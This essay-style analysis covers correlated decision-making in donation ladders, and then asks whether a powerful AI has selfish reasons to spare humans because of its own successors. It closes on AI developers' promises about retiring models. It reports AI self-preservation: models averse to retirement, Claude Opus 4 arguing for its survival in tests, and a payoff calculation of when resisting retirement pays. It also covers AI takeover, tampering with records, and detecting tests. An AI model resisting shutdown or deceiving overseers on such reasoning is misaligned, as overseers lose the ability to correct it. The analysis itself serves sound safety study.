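Oesterheld derives this condition for two players who can help each other. It also applies to the ladder because what you receive depends on one other person's choice. With b = 5 and c = 2, the difference between the two probabilities must be above 0.4. If your predecessor is 80% likely to do what you do, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so giving is worth $4 and keeping is worth $1 + $2 = $3. If your predecessor is only 65% likely to do what you do, giving is worth $3.25 and keeping is worth $3.75.

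If we call the difference r, the condition becomes r > c / b. This has the same form as the condition for two players who keep meeting, p > c / b, where p is the chance that they meet again. Here r, which measures similarity, replaces p.

r depends on how much your own decision should change your estimate of your predecessor's, so you can easily overestimate it by looking at how often people agree. Suppose that 90% of people give, each for unrelated reasons. Any two people will make the same choice 82% of the time, but you learn nothing about your predecessor's choice from your own, because your predecessor was 90% likely to give either way. So r is zero, and a selfish player should keep the $2.

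The condition also has to allow for the chance of being first, since a first player receives nothing. If that chance is f, giving is better when

(1 − f) × r × b > c.

In a list of ten players, f is one tenth, so r must be above about 0.44. If r is 0.6, the list must have at least four players.

Lists may also vary in length, with each player followed by another with probability p. Lists then have 1 / (1 − p) players on average, one of whom is first, so a player drawn at random from many such lists is first with probability 1 − p. The condition becomes p × r × b > c. For players who are certain to choose alike, this is the same as the condition in the pension game, p × b > c, although p is now the chance that you had a predecessor rather than the chance that a successor would arrive to pay you.

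### When the players know their places

If the players can see their numbers, player 1 knows that nobody comes before, so giving can't be evidence that a predecessor gave too, and player 1 keeps the $2. Player 2 works this out, expects nothing from player 1, and also keeps the money. Player 3 foresees that and does the same, as does each later player. Player 42 may have a near-copy as a predecessor and still refuse to give, purely from thinking about the 41 players before.

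In a pension scheme, cooperation unravels backwards from the last player, whom nobody will pay, but people can keep the scheme going if they don't know when it will end. An endless future doesn't help in the ladder, because cooperation there unravels forwards from the first player, who received nothing. Every line that has begun has a first player, so the only uncertainty that can help is players' uncertainty about their position in the line.

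A player in the middle who reasons differently can have the same effect as player 1. If players 1 to 19 all give but everyone knows that player 20 decides by another method, player 21 can't treat giving as evidence about player 20. Player 21 then keeps the money, and player 22 can foresee this.

Oesterheld suggests that people far down the list might do better not to think this through. Player 42 could just reason that player 41 is in almost the same position and will probably choose alike. Hofstadter had noticed a similar danger in thinking too hard. In a game he credits to Bob Wolf, twenty people can each press a button for a certain $100, but if nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000. Refraining seems the obvious choice until a player suspects that someone else might waver, then notices that this suspicion is itself a kind of wavering, which the others probably share. Hofstadter calls this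 "reverberant doubt" and thinks the quickest reasoners would fall into it first. Pressing becomes the better choice if each of the other players has less than about an 89% chance of refraining.

### What the players already know

A reliable prediction of the other players' choices undermines correlated choice, as knowing your number does. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who is almost perfect at predicting how people play such games. Before you post your answer, he tells you that eighteen of the nineteen other players will defect. Your own choice now adds almost nothing to what you know about theirs, so correlation gives you no reason to cooperate. The same would be true if he had said they would all cooperate.

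This is a serious problem for real generations, which usually know what their predecessors did. People who inherit a forest can see that somebody left it standing. An evidential decision theorist among them would cut down the trees, for the same reason that one who has reached town refuses to pay the driver.

Updateless players avoid both problems by setting aside what they have learned about their position and their predecessor. Suppose ten updateless players will all follow the same policy. They average $4.50 if everyone gives and $2 if nobody does. Excusing player 1 from giving would save that player $2 but cost player 2 $5, which lowers the average to $4.20. The same is true of every other player except player 10. Player 10's gift would go to nobody, so excusing player 10 raises the average to $4.70. Cooperation doesn't unravel as a result, because nobody else's payoff depends on what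 player 10 does.

Under this policy, Player 1 gives up $2 and certainly gets nothing, like the first generation to limit its pollution in Gardiner's problem. Oesterheld's main argument for updateless choice is that people who don't yet know how things will turn out would want to bind themselves. Suppose that a reliable predictor will toss a coin and ask you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor will give you $10,000, provided you would have paid on tails. Binding yourself to pay before the toss is worth $4,950 on average.

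But player 1 may never have been in such a position. The first people to burn coal on a large scale, for example, did not start out uncertain about which generation they belonged to. Oesterheld mentions other justifications for updateless choice that don't rely on earlier commitments, but considers them less well established. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs will reject them, since player 1 knows exactly what each option brings. Drescher, by contrast, thinks it can make sense to help others for the sake of a benefit you already know you have received.

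### Whom to help

If your successor doesn't reason as you do, you can keep the $2 without weakening the argument for cooperation. Your predecessor may follow the same rule, but it doesn't exclude you, because you do reason that way. Oesterheld concludes that players can safely refuse to help anyone who wouldn't cooperate for these reasons.

Narrower exclusions are risky. He imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate except people called Dennis. The other players have no reason to adopt this rule, but each could invent a similar one in their own favour. Dennis's reasoning is, if anything, evidence that others are making exceptions for themselves. Similarly, a player who refuses to give to successors from another town should expect a predecessor to have found a similar excuse for not giving.

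Correlated choice is therefore a poor substitute for morality. It gives people no reason to help young children or animals, which don't reason about such games, or philosophers who reject the argument. Oesterheld says he cares about them for other reasons.

### Whether evidence is a reason to act

Causal decision theorists reject the argument at its first step. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. He thinks each should confess, because confessing shortens her own sentence whatever the other does. He grants that people who stay silent do better in this situation, but doesn't accept that this makes silence rational.

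No experiment could settle the dispute. Even if you give to your copy and your copy gives to you, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have given anyway and that you wasted the 2 you gave up. Oesterheld accepts that superrationality is untestable in this sense.

Critics often argue that if the evidence an action provides counted as a reason for or against it, people would have to make foolish medical decisions. In one example, devised by Yudkowsky, a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, while gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum is clearly sensible, even though it seems to be evidence that one has the gene.

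Oesterheld has two replies. First, if the gene works by giving people a craving for gum, someone who decides by weighing the study learns little about their genes from the decision. Second, under some decision theories, people should take account of others who reason as they do but ignore correlations that come from a shared cause such as a gene. So a player can donate in the ladder and still chew gum.

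Even a causal decision theorist who knew that she would be copied tonight, and that she and her copies would play a game together tomorrow, would have good reason to commit to cooperating now, because the copies would inherit the commitment. But this doesn't help in a chain where each player appears after the previous one. The gifts a player receives come from earlier players, and a commitment she makes today can't affect what they do.

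Schwarz prefers a simpler solution, that people care about one another. A prisoner who minds her clone's sentence as much as her own has good reason to stay silent. In the ladder, someone who cared enough about their successor would give in any position, even first, and whether or not they had received anything, so cooperation among such people wouldn't unravel. Such concern may well be the better explanation of why most people in Hauser and colleagues' experiment left something for the next group, but it doesn't settle what a selfish player should do.

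### How alike real people are

Oesterheld doubts that correlated choice matters much between people on Earth. They usually have better evidence about one another than their own decisions, and they can often reward and punish each other directly. He applies the idea to distant parts of the universe because there may be so many agents there. If your cooperating made each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you could expect ten million more to cooperate.

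Such numbers don't help in the ladder, because each player has only one predecessor who can give to them. But suppose gifts lasted, so that each player could give up $2 to make every later player $5 better off, as someone might by draining a marsh. A player with ten predecessors would then need an r of only 0.04, since their decision would be evidence about ten gifts.

However, even an r of 0.04 may be too high for earlier generations. Oesterheld explains that when you act for a particular reason, you learn nothing about how people without that reason act. Someone who plants trees because of this argument can't infer that medieval villagers, who had never heard of it, planted them too. The first generation to act on the argument is therefore in much the same position as player 1.

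There is some evidence that people treat their own choices as a guide to other people's. Oesterheld cites an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 97% of players defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they didn't know the other player's choice, only 63% defected. This pattern would be expected if people cooperate partly because they hope the other is thinking along the same lines, though the usual explanation is that they are being irrational. Because generations normally know what they inherited, the 84% defection rate after known cooperation may be more relevant to them.

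Drescher said in his talk that he knew of no satisfactory account of how far the argument applies to people who are not perfectly rational. Researchers have continued to work on related questions, including cooperation between agents in unequal positions. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists this work through 2025 in its *Overview*, but says there that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

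### A miserable life

One of Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory concerns a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed the theory. He would rather live miserably than not exist. If the theory recommended having no children, his father might well have had none, and he would not exist. So according to Schwarz, the theory tells him to have children.

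Let a life without children be worth 5 to him, a life with children 3, and never existing 0. He already exists, so he is choosing between 3 and 5, like a player who has received a gift and must decide whether to pass one on. Suppose his father would have had children with a probability of 80% if the theory recommended having children and 20% if it didn't. A policy of having children is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and a policy of having none is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1. The theory therefore recommends having children, which gives him a life worth 3, while a causal decision theorist in his place would have none and get a life worth 5.

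Two readers of Schwarz's essay objected that the story is inconsistent. They argued that the first ancestor in the line had no father whose choice mirrored his own, so he would have had no children and the line would have ended. One of them added that the father's situation must therefore have differed from the son's, which breaks the connection between their choices. Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

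His reply seems fair, because a decision theory should work for people who know little about their ancestors. The readers' argument also works only if the first ancestor takes into account that he is first. An updateless first ancestor would have children for the same reason that player 1 gives away $2, and every generation after him would be miserable.

Another reader thought the comparison with causal decision theorists was unfair, because the two kinds of son face different choices. A causal decision theorist does well here only because his father followed the other theory. If his father had reasoned as he does, he would probably never have been born. That is a good reason to think a family of causal decision theorists would die out, but the son already exists and is deciding whether to be miserable, not which theory his family should follow.

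Most people would probably tell the son not to have children, though many of them might want a player in the ladder to pass on the $5. Part of the difference may be that the player's gift makes someone else better off. The son's sacrifice produces a child who will be as miserable as his father if he follows the same theory.

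## Whether an AI has reason to spare its makers because of its own successors

An AI far more powerful than people may one day face another AI far more powerful than itself. Several writers have argued that this gives it a selfish reason to treat people well. Like a worker with retired parents and growing children, it comes between an earlier generation and a later one, and it would benefit from a custom by which the strong spare those who came before them.

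### From a golden rule to letters for machines

The idea seems to go back to the statistician I. J. Good. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) credits him with a "Meta-Golden Rule", paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it. Vinge thought the idea wonderful, but most of his friends didn't believe it because it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

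Good (1962) suggested in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one that would replace it. He thought people could overcome this reluctance by letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses AIs directly and tries to explain what they would gain by sparing people. He points out that an AI that builds another AI will have the same trouble controlling it that people had controlling the first. He advises the AI to set the example it wants its successor to follow, since "your own future will cooperate with you if you cooperate with your past". He also proposes a bargain in which people create AI and the AI treats them kindly in return. Later parties, including the AI's "grandchildren", would judge whether they can trust it by how it treated people.

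In 2023 four authors published an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. One of their many arguments was that even an AI without rivals might create agents that could harm it. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and restated this argument, saying that an AI that spares humanity helps establish a norm against eliminating one's creators without overriding reasons, and so has less to fear from its own creations.

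The argument comes in two versions. In one, the successor sees how the AI treated people and responds, as younger workers do in the pension game. In the other, nobody responds to anything, but the AI's decision is evidence of what a similar successor will decide. Both versions depend on four premises:

1. The AI expects a stronger successor that it doesn't control.
2. The successor will know how the AI treated people, or will reason as the AI does.
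3. Sparing people costs the AI less than better treatment later is worth to it.
4. People are among those whom the custom protects.

### If the successor can see what happened

Let A, B and C be three AIs that come to power one after another, each stronger than the last. Suppose that an AI loses 2 units by sparing those who came before it and gains 5 if its successor spares it. B will spare A only if A spared people. If B arrives with probability p, A can expect 5p − 2 from sparing people and nothing from destroying them, so A spares them if p is above 0.4.

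A can believe the threat, because B saves 2 units by carrying it out. But A needs to believe that B would otherwise be kind, and B has a reason to be kind only if C will judge B in the same way. As in the pension game, there is also a bad equilibrium, in which every AI destroys its makers because it expects no mercy from its successors whatever it does.

Letters to future AIs might help settle which custom those AIs follow. Turchin argues that any AI that reads his message will know that the others have read it too, which should help them coordinate. This is a reasonable use for a public text, but an AI can know that others have read some advice without knowing whether they will take it. In Offerman and colleagues' pension experiment, students who read such advice still withheld payment more often than not.

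B must also find out what A did. A would be the main source of this information and would have a motive to lie, like a business owner selling a firm with a bad history. But other evidence might survive. Chakrabarti suggests that aliens could tell whether the humans they met were an original population or recent copies of an exterminated one, perhaps from the radio signals that Earth has sent out for decades. An AI that A had built might be able to read A's records, unless A had edited them.

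An AI might also worry that it is being tested. According to Turchin, a self-improving AI will probably test each new version of itself in a simulation and switch off any version that isn't kind to its creators. So an AI that seems to have people at its mercy may be in such a test. He puts the chance that an AI is in a simulation at 50% or more, the chance that the simulation is a test of its behaviour at 10%, and the chance that the test is about its treatment of its creators at 10%. Multiplied together, these give 0.5%. He asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on people, which is 5,000 times smaller.

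These figures are guesses. Donald Hobson objected to an early version of the message that an AI that cares only about the real world can ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation, because nothing it does there matters to it. Turchin replies that a developer may release only the versions that pass, so a version that wants to affect the real world has to behave well in the test. That seems right for an AI that is under test, but its incentive then comes from its predecessor, and kind treatment by a later AI would be an added benefit.

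### If the choice is only evidence

Oesterheld describes a case in which nobody needs to observe what anyone else does. The universe contains many civilisations at very different levels of development, and most hide, so none knows which is the most powerful. You lead one of them and come across another that still suffers from diseases you could cure in an instant. Your advisers want you to destroy it and take its resources.

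Oesterheld thinks you have good reason to hold back if your decision is correlated strongly enough with those of other civilisations. Somewhere a stronger civilisation may be deciding what to do about yours. If it reasons as you do, your restraint is evidence that it will also hold back. Vinge had hinted at something similar when he wrote that if people could follow Good's rule, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in our universe.

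This has the same structure as the donation ladder, with strength in place of position. If every civilisation revealed its strength, the strongest could abandon restraint first, then the next strongest, and so on down, just as giving breaks down when players know their positions. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might hide partly to prevent this.

An AI deciding whether to spare people is in a better position than a villager who has inherited a forest and already knows what earlier people did, because the AI's successor hasn't decided anything yet. An evidential decision theorist could therefore spare people because doing so would be evidence that its successor will spare it, without ignoring anything it already knows. A causal decision theorist would still see no reason to spare them unless the successor would respond to its choice.

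The harder question is how alike the two AIs would be. If r is how much the AI's choice changes the probability that its successor is kind, sparing people is worthwhile when p × r × b is greater than c. With b = 5, c = 2 and a 90% chance of a successor (p = 0.9), r must be above about 0.44. Oesterheld thinks that two AIs built explicitly on the same decision theory might be more closely correlated than two humans. A short companion piece, *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, adds that this kind of reasoning may matter more for AIs than for other agents, because their source code can be read and copied.

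But a much more intelligent successor might use a different decision theory, or might have worked out that nothing stronger will ever follow it. The AI might also know enough about its successor's design to predict what the successor will do. Its own choice would then give it very little further evidence about the successor's behavior.

If the successor responds to what it sees, the AI could mistreat people wherever no record would survive. But if the AI's choice is only evidence of how its successor will act, mistreating people in secret is as bad a sign as doing it openly.

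### An AI with nothing to fear from a successor

An AI that is certain to be the last has no reason of either kind to spare people. Complete certainty is unlikely, and if the AI loses only 0.01 units by sparing people, instead of 2, a chance of a successor above 0.2% is enough to outweigh the loss. But the AI must also believe that its successor will expect a successor of its own. The AI has little to gain from impressing a successor that is likely to be sure it is the last.

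An AI that can build successors with exactly its own goals doesn't have this reason to spare its makers. Suppose such an AI, A, wants paperclips and can make sure that its successor, B, wants them too. B will make paperclips whether or not A spared people, so A loses nothing by destroying them. The same is true if A improves itself, as Good suggested, and keeps its goals. The argument for sparing people is therefore strongest for an AI that can't control its successors' goals.

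Turchin gives reasons to think many AIs will be in that position. An AI that makes large changes to its own design has to solve the control problem again at each step. He argues that a successor with the wrong goals would be worse for the AI than being switched off, because people might later correct and restart it, but the successor would never allow this. He therefore advises AIs to improve slowly, by learning and acquiring more hardware. An AI that took this advice would have less reason to fear its successors, and so less reason to spare people because of them. However, Turchin thinks it would need people's help for longer.

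Distance might also weaken an AI's control. Chakrabarti notes that the speed of light limits how closely an AI can supervise distant agents, whose goals might drift from its own. If it sent a copy of itself even to the nearest star beyond the Sun, it would wait more than eight years for the answer to any question.

The stronger AI might also come from somewhere else, such as a rival company or another planet. In that case a norm against eliminating one's creators would not protect A, because A did not create the newcomer. Good's rule would still apply, since it covers everyone weaker, but an AI that followed it would have to spare every weaker civilisation it met as well as its makers.

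### The price of sparing people

How much an AI gives up by sparing people depends heavily on what it leaves them. Turchin estimates that a habitat in space would need about 10 tonnes of material per person, or roughly 100 billion tonnes for all of humanity. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much. He concludes that an AI could house everyone using less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available solid matter in the Solar System.

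An AI would give up much more by leaving people the Earth, especially if it were in a hurry to build something enormous. By Turchin's figures, the planet contains about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner Solar System. He hopes that the AI would find asteroids easier to mine, because the Earth's gravity makes it hard to lift material into space.

Asking the AI to give up very little helps the argument less than it seems to. Suppose the custom is that the strong leave the weak a millionth of their resources. The AI then gives up a millionth of what it has and can hope for a millionth of what its successor has. If both have the same amount, the AI can never come out ahead, because it is certain to lose its millionth and may get nothing back.

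The custom becomes attractive if the successor will be much richer. If B will control a hundred times as much as A, A gives up 1 unit for a chance of receiving 100. Sparing people is worthwhile for A if it raises the chance of kind treatment by more than one percentage point. An AI that expects enormous growth could therefore have a good reason to be generous while it is still relatively poor.

This assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, as an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would. An AI that mainly wants to go on existing might value a small refuge almost as much as a galaxy. It would then have much more to gain from the custom than it gives up.

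The AI might also choose a form of mercy that takes fewer resources than letting people live. Turchin asks any AI that must kill people to do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or keeping scans of them. If the AI's choice is evidence of what its successor will do, an AI that stores people this way should expect its successor to store it too.

### Whether people are covered

Suppose A destroys humanity and B, C and every later AI follow the rule "spare any AI that came before you". A gets the same protection from B as if it had spared people, and keeps the 2 units it would have given up to spare them. B and C are no worse off, since people's survival was worth nothing to them. This is the temptation to restart that Prescott and Ríos-Rull described, with A as the founder of a new custom. In their examples, the next generation had to give something up for the founder. Here the only losers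 would be people, who would have no say in which custom the AIs chose.

Such a custom is stable if each AI expects the next to follow it. An appeal to successors therefore has to explain why they would care what happened to people in particular. One possibility is that B isn't sure the custom would protect it, because C might see B as a primitive device, as different from itself as B is from people. B might then prefer a broad rule that protects anything weaker and distrust an AI that had followed a narrow one.

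Oesterheld's warning against narrow exclusions partly supports this. An AI that decided to spare only machines should worry about a successor that spares only machines built after a certain year.

However, Oesterheld thinks players can safely exclude only those who wouldn't cooperate for the same reasons, and many people may be in that group. In his companion piece, he suspects that human minds are less closely correlated with AIs than with other evolved minds, which would make kindness between people and AIs less important to both sides. He still concludes that people should try to cooperate with AIs. He expects AIs to think about such cooperation before they know in detail how people behave, and to do best by committing themselves at that point.

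Another difficulty is how people have treated animals. Vinge wrote that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, and people have not spared these animals much. A rule like defector-detector excuses those who punish defectors, so under it an AI could treat people badly and claim that they had already broken the custom.

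Chakrabarti concedes that people have often mistreated weaker creatures, but calls humanity a work in progress, citing opposition to factory farming and the long effort to end slavery. This might persuade an AI that gives credit for improvement. An AI that wanted an excuse not to spare humans could still find one, but its successor would have to decide whether to accept that excuse.

### An AI that gives only to get

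In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, functional decision theorists pay the driver who rescues them from the desert because her help depended on a prediction that they would pay, not out of gratitude.

People who build an AI may be more like a driver who would rescue anyone. Suppose a company would release 90% of the AIs that would later reciprocate and 89% of those that wouldn't, because it can hardly tell them apart and its competitors are close behind. By the rule for the hitchhiker, reciprocating is worthwhile only if the AI gives up less than about 1% of what release is worth to it. If the AI can tell afterward that the company would have released it in any case, reciprocating isn't worth any sacrifice.

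To change this, the company would have to understand the AI well enough to predict what it would do many years later, when nobody could stop it. An AI that planned to cheat would try to look exactly like one that didn't. A company that could tell the two apart could probably also build an AI that was kind without any bargain, so the bargain would add little.

Turchin replies that if people generally expected ingratitude, some of them would never build AI. Others might build one with different training data and different goals, so the AI that wants paperclips would never exist. This gives an AI a reason to be the kind that people expect to be grateful. But the argument works only if the people who build AIs can predict gratitude well and would stop if they expected ingratitude, and Turchin admits that somebody is likely to build AI whatever he decides.

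The successor argument avoids part of the objection because the reward comes from B instead of the makers. It doesn't matter that people couldn't read A's mind if B can. But B also gives only to get something in return, so it must have something to gain by treating A according to how A treated people. B might reason that A is perfectly reliable towards those who can check its intentions and ruthless towards those who can't. If B can check, it may be willing to deal with A regardless of how A treated people.

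A defender can answer that A won't be able to check on B. Once B is in control, A will be as helpless as people were, and only a custom that protects the helpless can save it. This explains why A would want such a custom, but not why B would follow it. B will do so only if it expects to be helpless one day too, or to meet others who punish those who prey on the weak.

Functional decision theory doesn't settle the question by itself. Under that theory, an AI should spare people if enough of the powerful agents it might meet would reward it for doing so, and should destroy people if most of those agents would not care. Nobody has any evidence about such agents. Training might also make an AI kind, but it would then spare people without this argument. Turchin gives his message, or a better one like it, only about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

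### Restraint based on what people produce

A powerful AI might also spare people because it wants what they will make. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc and produce more of it. If a government can punish theft at a cost lower than the harm the theft does, the AI buys zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then removes people's defences one at a time.

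Suppose the AI is too strong to punish and people can't escape. It can take everything now, which leaves people with little reason to produce more, or take a moderate amount every year. Say that taking everything is worth 10 to the AI this year and 1 in each later year, while moderate taxation is worth 4 every year. If δ is the weight it gives to each year compared with the year before, taxation is better when

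δ ≥ (10 − 4) / (10 − 1),

which is about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead. If people can flee to a rival AI that takes less, the same calculation applies, with the loss of people in place of their loss of motivation.

Even an AI with only one chance to steal might hold back, because people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, leaving little to take. If buying a large amount of zinc is worth 5 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 2, it will pay them in advance if it values a later benefit at least 0.4 times as much as the same benefit now. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

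The model leaves out the AI's option of replacing people. Suppose machines using the same land and energy would bring it 6 a year. Taking everything would then be worth 10 this year and 6 in every later year, compared with 4 a year from taxing people, so the AI would do better by taking everything however patient it was. Thompson argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in simple work while the AI used its computing power for harder problems. That explains why the AI might trade with existing people, but not why it would leave them resources it could use better itself.

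An AI in this model could show restraint and still treat people badly. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people, and expects a patient AI to provide food, healthcare and education only to the extent that they raise output.

Thompson's argument could protect people even from an AI that expected no successor, since it might tax them instead of destroying them if it valued their work. The successor argument could also protect people who produced nothing, but only if the AI feared its successor. Thompson also assumes that the AI is strong enough to control any agents it creates, and contrasts this with Gans's 2018 argument that a paperclip-making AI might not try to seize all resources, because it would have to delegate the task to other AIs that it might be unable to control. Such an AI could protect itself by not building those AIs, whether or not it was kind to its makers.

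## AI developers and a succession of models

An AI developer usually stays in place, unlike workers, fishermen and the AIs of the previous section, who are all replaced by others. It trains a model, sells access to it for a year or two, replaces it with a better one, and repeats the process. A retired model can do nothing more for the developer, so any reward for treating it well must come from newer models.

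Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) analysed games of this kind in *Repeated Games with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*. A short-run player does whatever is best for it in its own round. A long-run player also cares about later rounds, so it may give something up now to keep the trust of the players who come next.

### When a developer keeps its word

Suppose a developer promises every model something for its retirement. Each model first decides whether to trust the developer, which here means helping the developer, for instance by reporting its own faults instead of hiding them. A model's trust raises the developer's payoff by g, and keeping the promise lowers it by k. Let δ be the weight the developer gives to each model's period relative to the one before. Each model trusts the developer if and only if the developer has kept all its earlier promises.

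When a promise falls due, the model has already given its help. Keeping the promise costs k now and brings g − k from every later model, for a total of

−k + δ(g − k) / (1 − δ).

Breaking it costs nothing now and brings nothing later. The developer therefore keeps its promise when

k ≤ δg.

With g = 5 and k = 2, δ must be at least 0.4, the same threshold as for two players who meet repeatedly. With δ = 0.8, the developer will keep promises with k up to 4.

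A model that knows the developer broke a promise to a retired model expects it to break the next one too, so withholding trust is its best choice even if it has no loyalty to the retired model. For the same reason, there is a second equilibrium in which no model trusts the developer and the developer keeps no promises.

The result holds only if each model knows how the developer treated earlier models, expects the developer still to care about later ones when the promise made to it falls due, wants what the developer has promised, and has something to withhold. If training makes models helpful whatever the developer does, the developer loses little by breaking a promise. For example, if only a tenth of g depends on the developer's record, the condition becomes k ≤ 0.1 × δg, and at δ = 0.8 the developer will keep only promises for which k is 0.4 or less.

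### What developers have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the clearest promises. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

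Anthropic gave four reasons. One was safety, because in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and behaved badly when the test left it no ethical way to do so. Two others were that some users value a particular model and that researchers still learn from old ones. The most speculative reason was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

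In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had grown attached to a model, and Anthropic did both.

Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and developers can apply for access. The model had expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users, so the company gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but do not edit. Anthropic did not promise other models the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that critics complain such gestures blur the line between philosophical caution and marketing.

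Anthropic had retired seven more Claude models by the end of November 2026, and Opus 4.5 is due for retirement in January 2027. Anthropic's list of retirement dates, *Model deprecations*, repeats the commitment to keep weights and says the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models. It expresses a hope, but not a commitment, to restore public access to past models at some point.

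Other developers rarely delete old models either, and some keep them running behind the scenes after removing them from their apps, according to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026). But a habit is a weaker basis for trust than a public promise, because nobody can say what would count as violating a habit. In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic had gone further than any other lab he knew of.

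As Anthropic says, keeping weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping every model available to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Suppose each old model costs 0.1 per period to run, and a new model's trust is worth 5. After fifty retirements, the bill is as large as the benefit and still growing. A model that could foresee this would not rely on a promise of permanent access. But if the cost of running each old model halved every period, the total bill would stay below 0.2.

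Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, call retiring models wrong because it closes off options while so much is uncertain. Their essay, written for Anima Labs, a research institute they founded, argues that most of the cost of keeping old models available lies in maintaining software, and that a non-profit foundation could take the models over. If that doesn't happen, they want developers to retire a model only when demand for it falls. How long a model stayed available would then depend partly on its own conduct. They point out that Sonnet 3.6 was still popular when Anthropic withdrew it.

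Deciding which models to retire based on user demand might reward bad conduct. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then brought it back after a public outcry. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks the users who protested had a misguided attachment to a servile and flattering personality. If he is right, this rule would favour models that flatter.

### A promise that doesn't depend on conduct

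Anthropic keeps a model's weights no matter how the model behaved. It is like the driver who would rescue anyone, so a selfish model has no reason to behave well in return.

Suppose a model acts as if running again were worth 5 to it, and an attempt to resist retirement would succeed one time in ten. If the developer deletes retired models, resisting is worth 0.5 on average and accepting retirement is worth nothing. Now suppose the developer keeps all weights, and the model sees a 20% chance that someone will run it again. Accepting is then worth 1, and resisting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, because the developer also keeps models that resist and fail. Keeping all weights reduces the advantage of resisting from 0.5 to 0.4 but doesn't remove it. If the developer deleted only the models that resisted and failed, resisting would be worth 0.5 and accepting would be worth 1, so the model would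 do better to accept.

Haggstrom has a different reason for wanting exceptions. He imagines a company finding, months after release, that a model can help people build biological weapons. He thinks the company should be free to delete the weights, and should not have promised to keep them, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. One of his readers suggested storing such a model offline under heavy security, at least for a time, so that researchers could study it. That would preserve the promise in most cases. A vague exception for "dangerous" models would weaken the promise, because later models could not easily tell a justified deletion from a breach.

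He also objects to the safety argument, saying that a developer that adopts a policy to avoid provoking a dangerous AI should never have released that AI. This objection is persuasive against expensive concessions, which might teach models that threats work. It is weaker against keeping weights, which costs little, applies to every model before any of them makes a demand, and also helps researchers.

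### Whether retirements damage trust

The most direct case against retiring models is Starlight's *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), written on behalf of Anima Labs but not reviewed by the institute's founders. Starlight argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that disregarding this harms the alignment of future models, meaning how well their goals fit what people want from them.

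The longer essay by Tessera and Janus explains how the harm might spread. Each generation of models learns from text by and about earlier ones. If that text shows developers discarding well-behaved models, newer models may learn that good behaviour isn't rewarded. Anima Labs therefore treats the relationship as a repeated game, in which both good and bad precedents accumulate. The institute considers storing weights insufficient, because being able to run a model again doesn't commit the developer to doing so, and the model's relationships with its users end in the meantime.

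The data come from an archive of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own retirement. Three AI models from different companies served as auditors, and the researchers varied the interviewer's tone and the depth of disclosure. Anima Labs reports that all current Claude models expressed a preference for continuing, whichever auditor took part. But Starlight finds the newer models much less averse to retirement than the older ones.

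This trend doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the argument. The number of retirements has grown with every generation, so if they were steadily destroying trust, newer models might be expected to object more. Starlight suspects that the newer models have instead adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the developer, in ways that damage them. That is possible, but the argument is hard to test if both protest and calm count as signs of harm.

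There are at least three other explanations. Anthropic says it tries to train models to view retirement more positively, and the training may have worked. The models may also have learned to say what evaluators want to hear. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, an essay about one of the newer models, Mowshowitz takes this possibility seriously and thinks Anthropic's handling of that model's welfare went badly wrong. The essay also includes the counterargument that a model's internal activity associated with emotions is harder to fake than its answers. Finally, models trained since November 2025 may have read that Anthropic will keep their weights, which would give them less reason to object, as Anthropic would hope.

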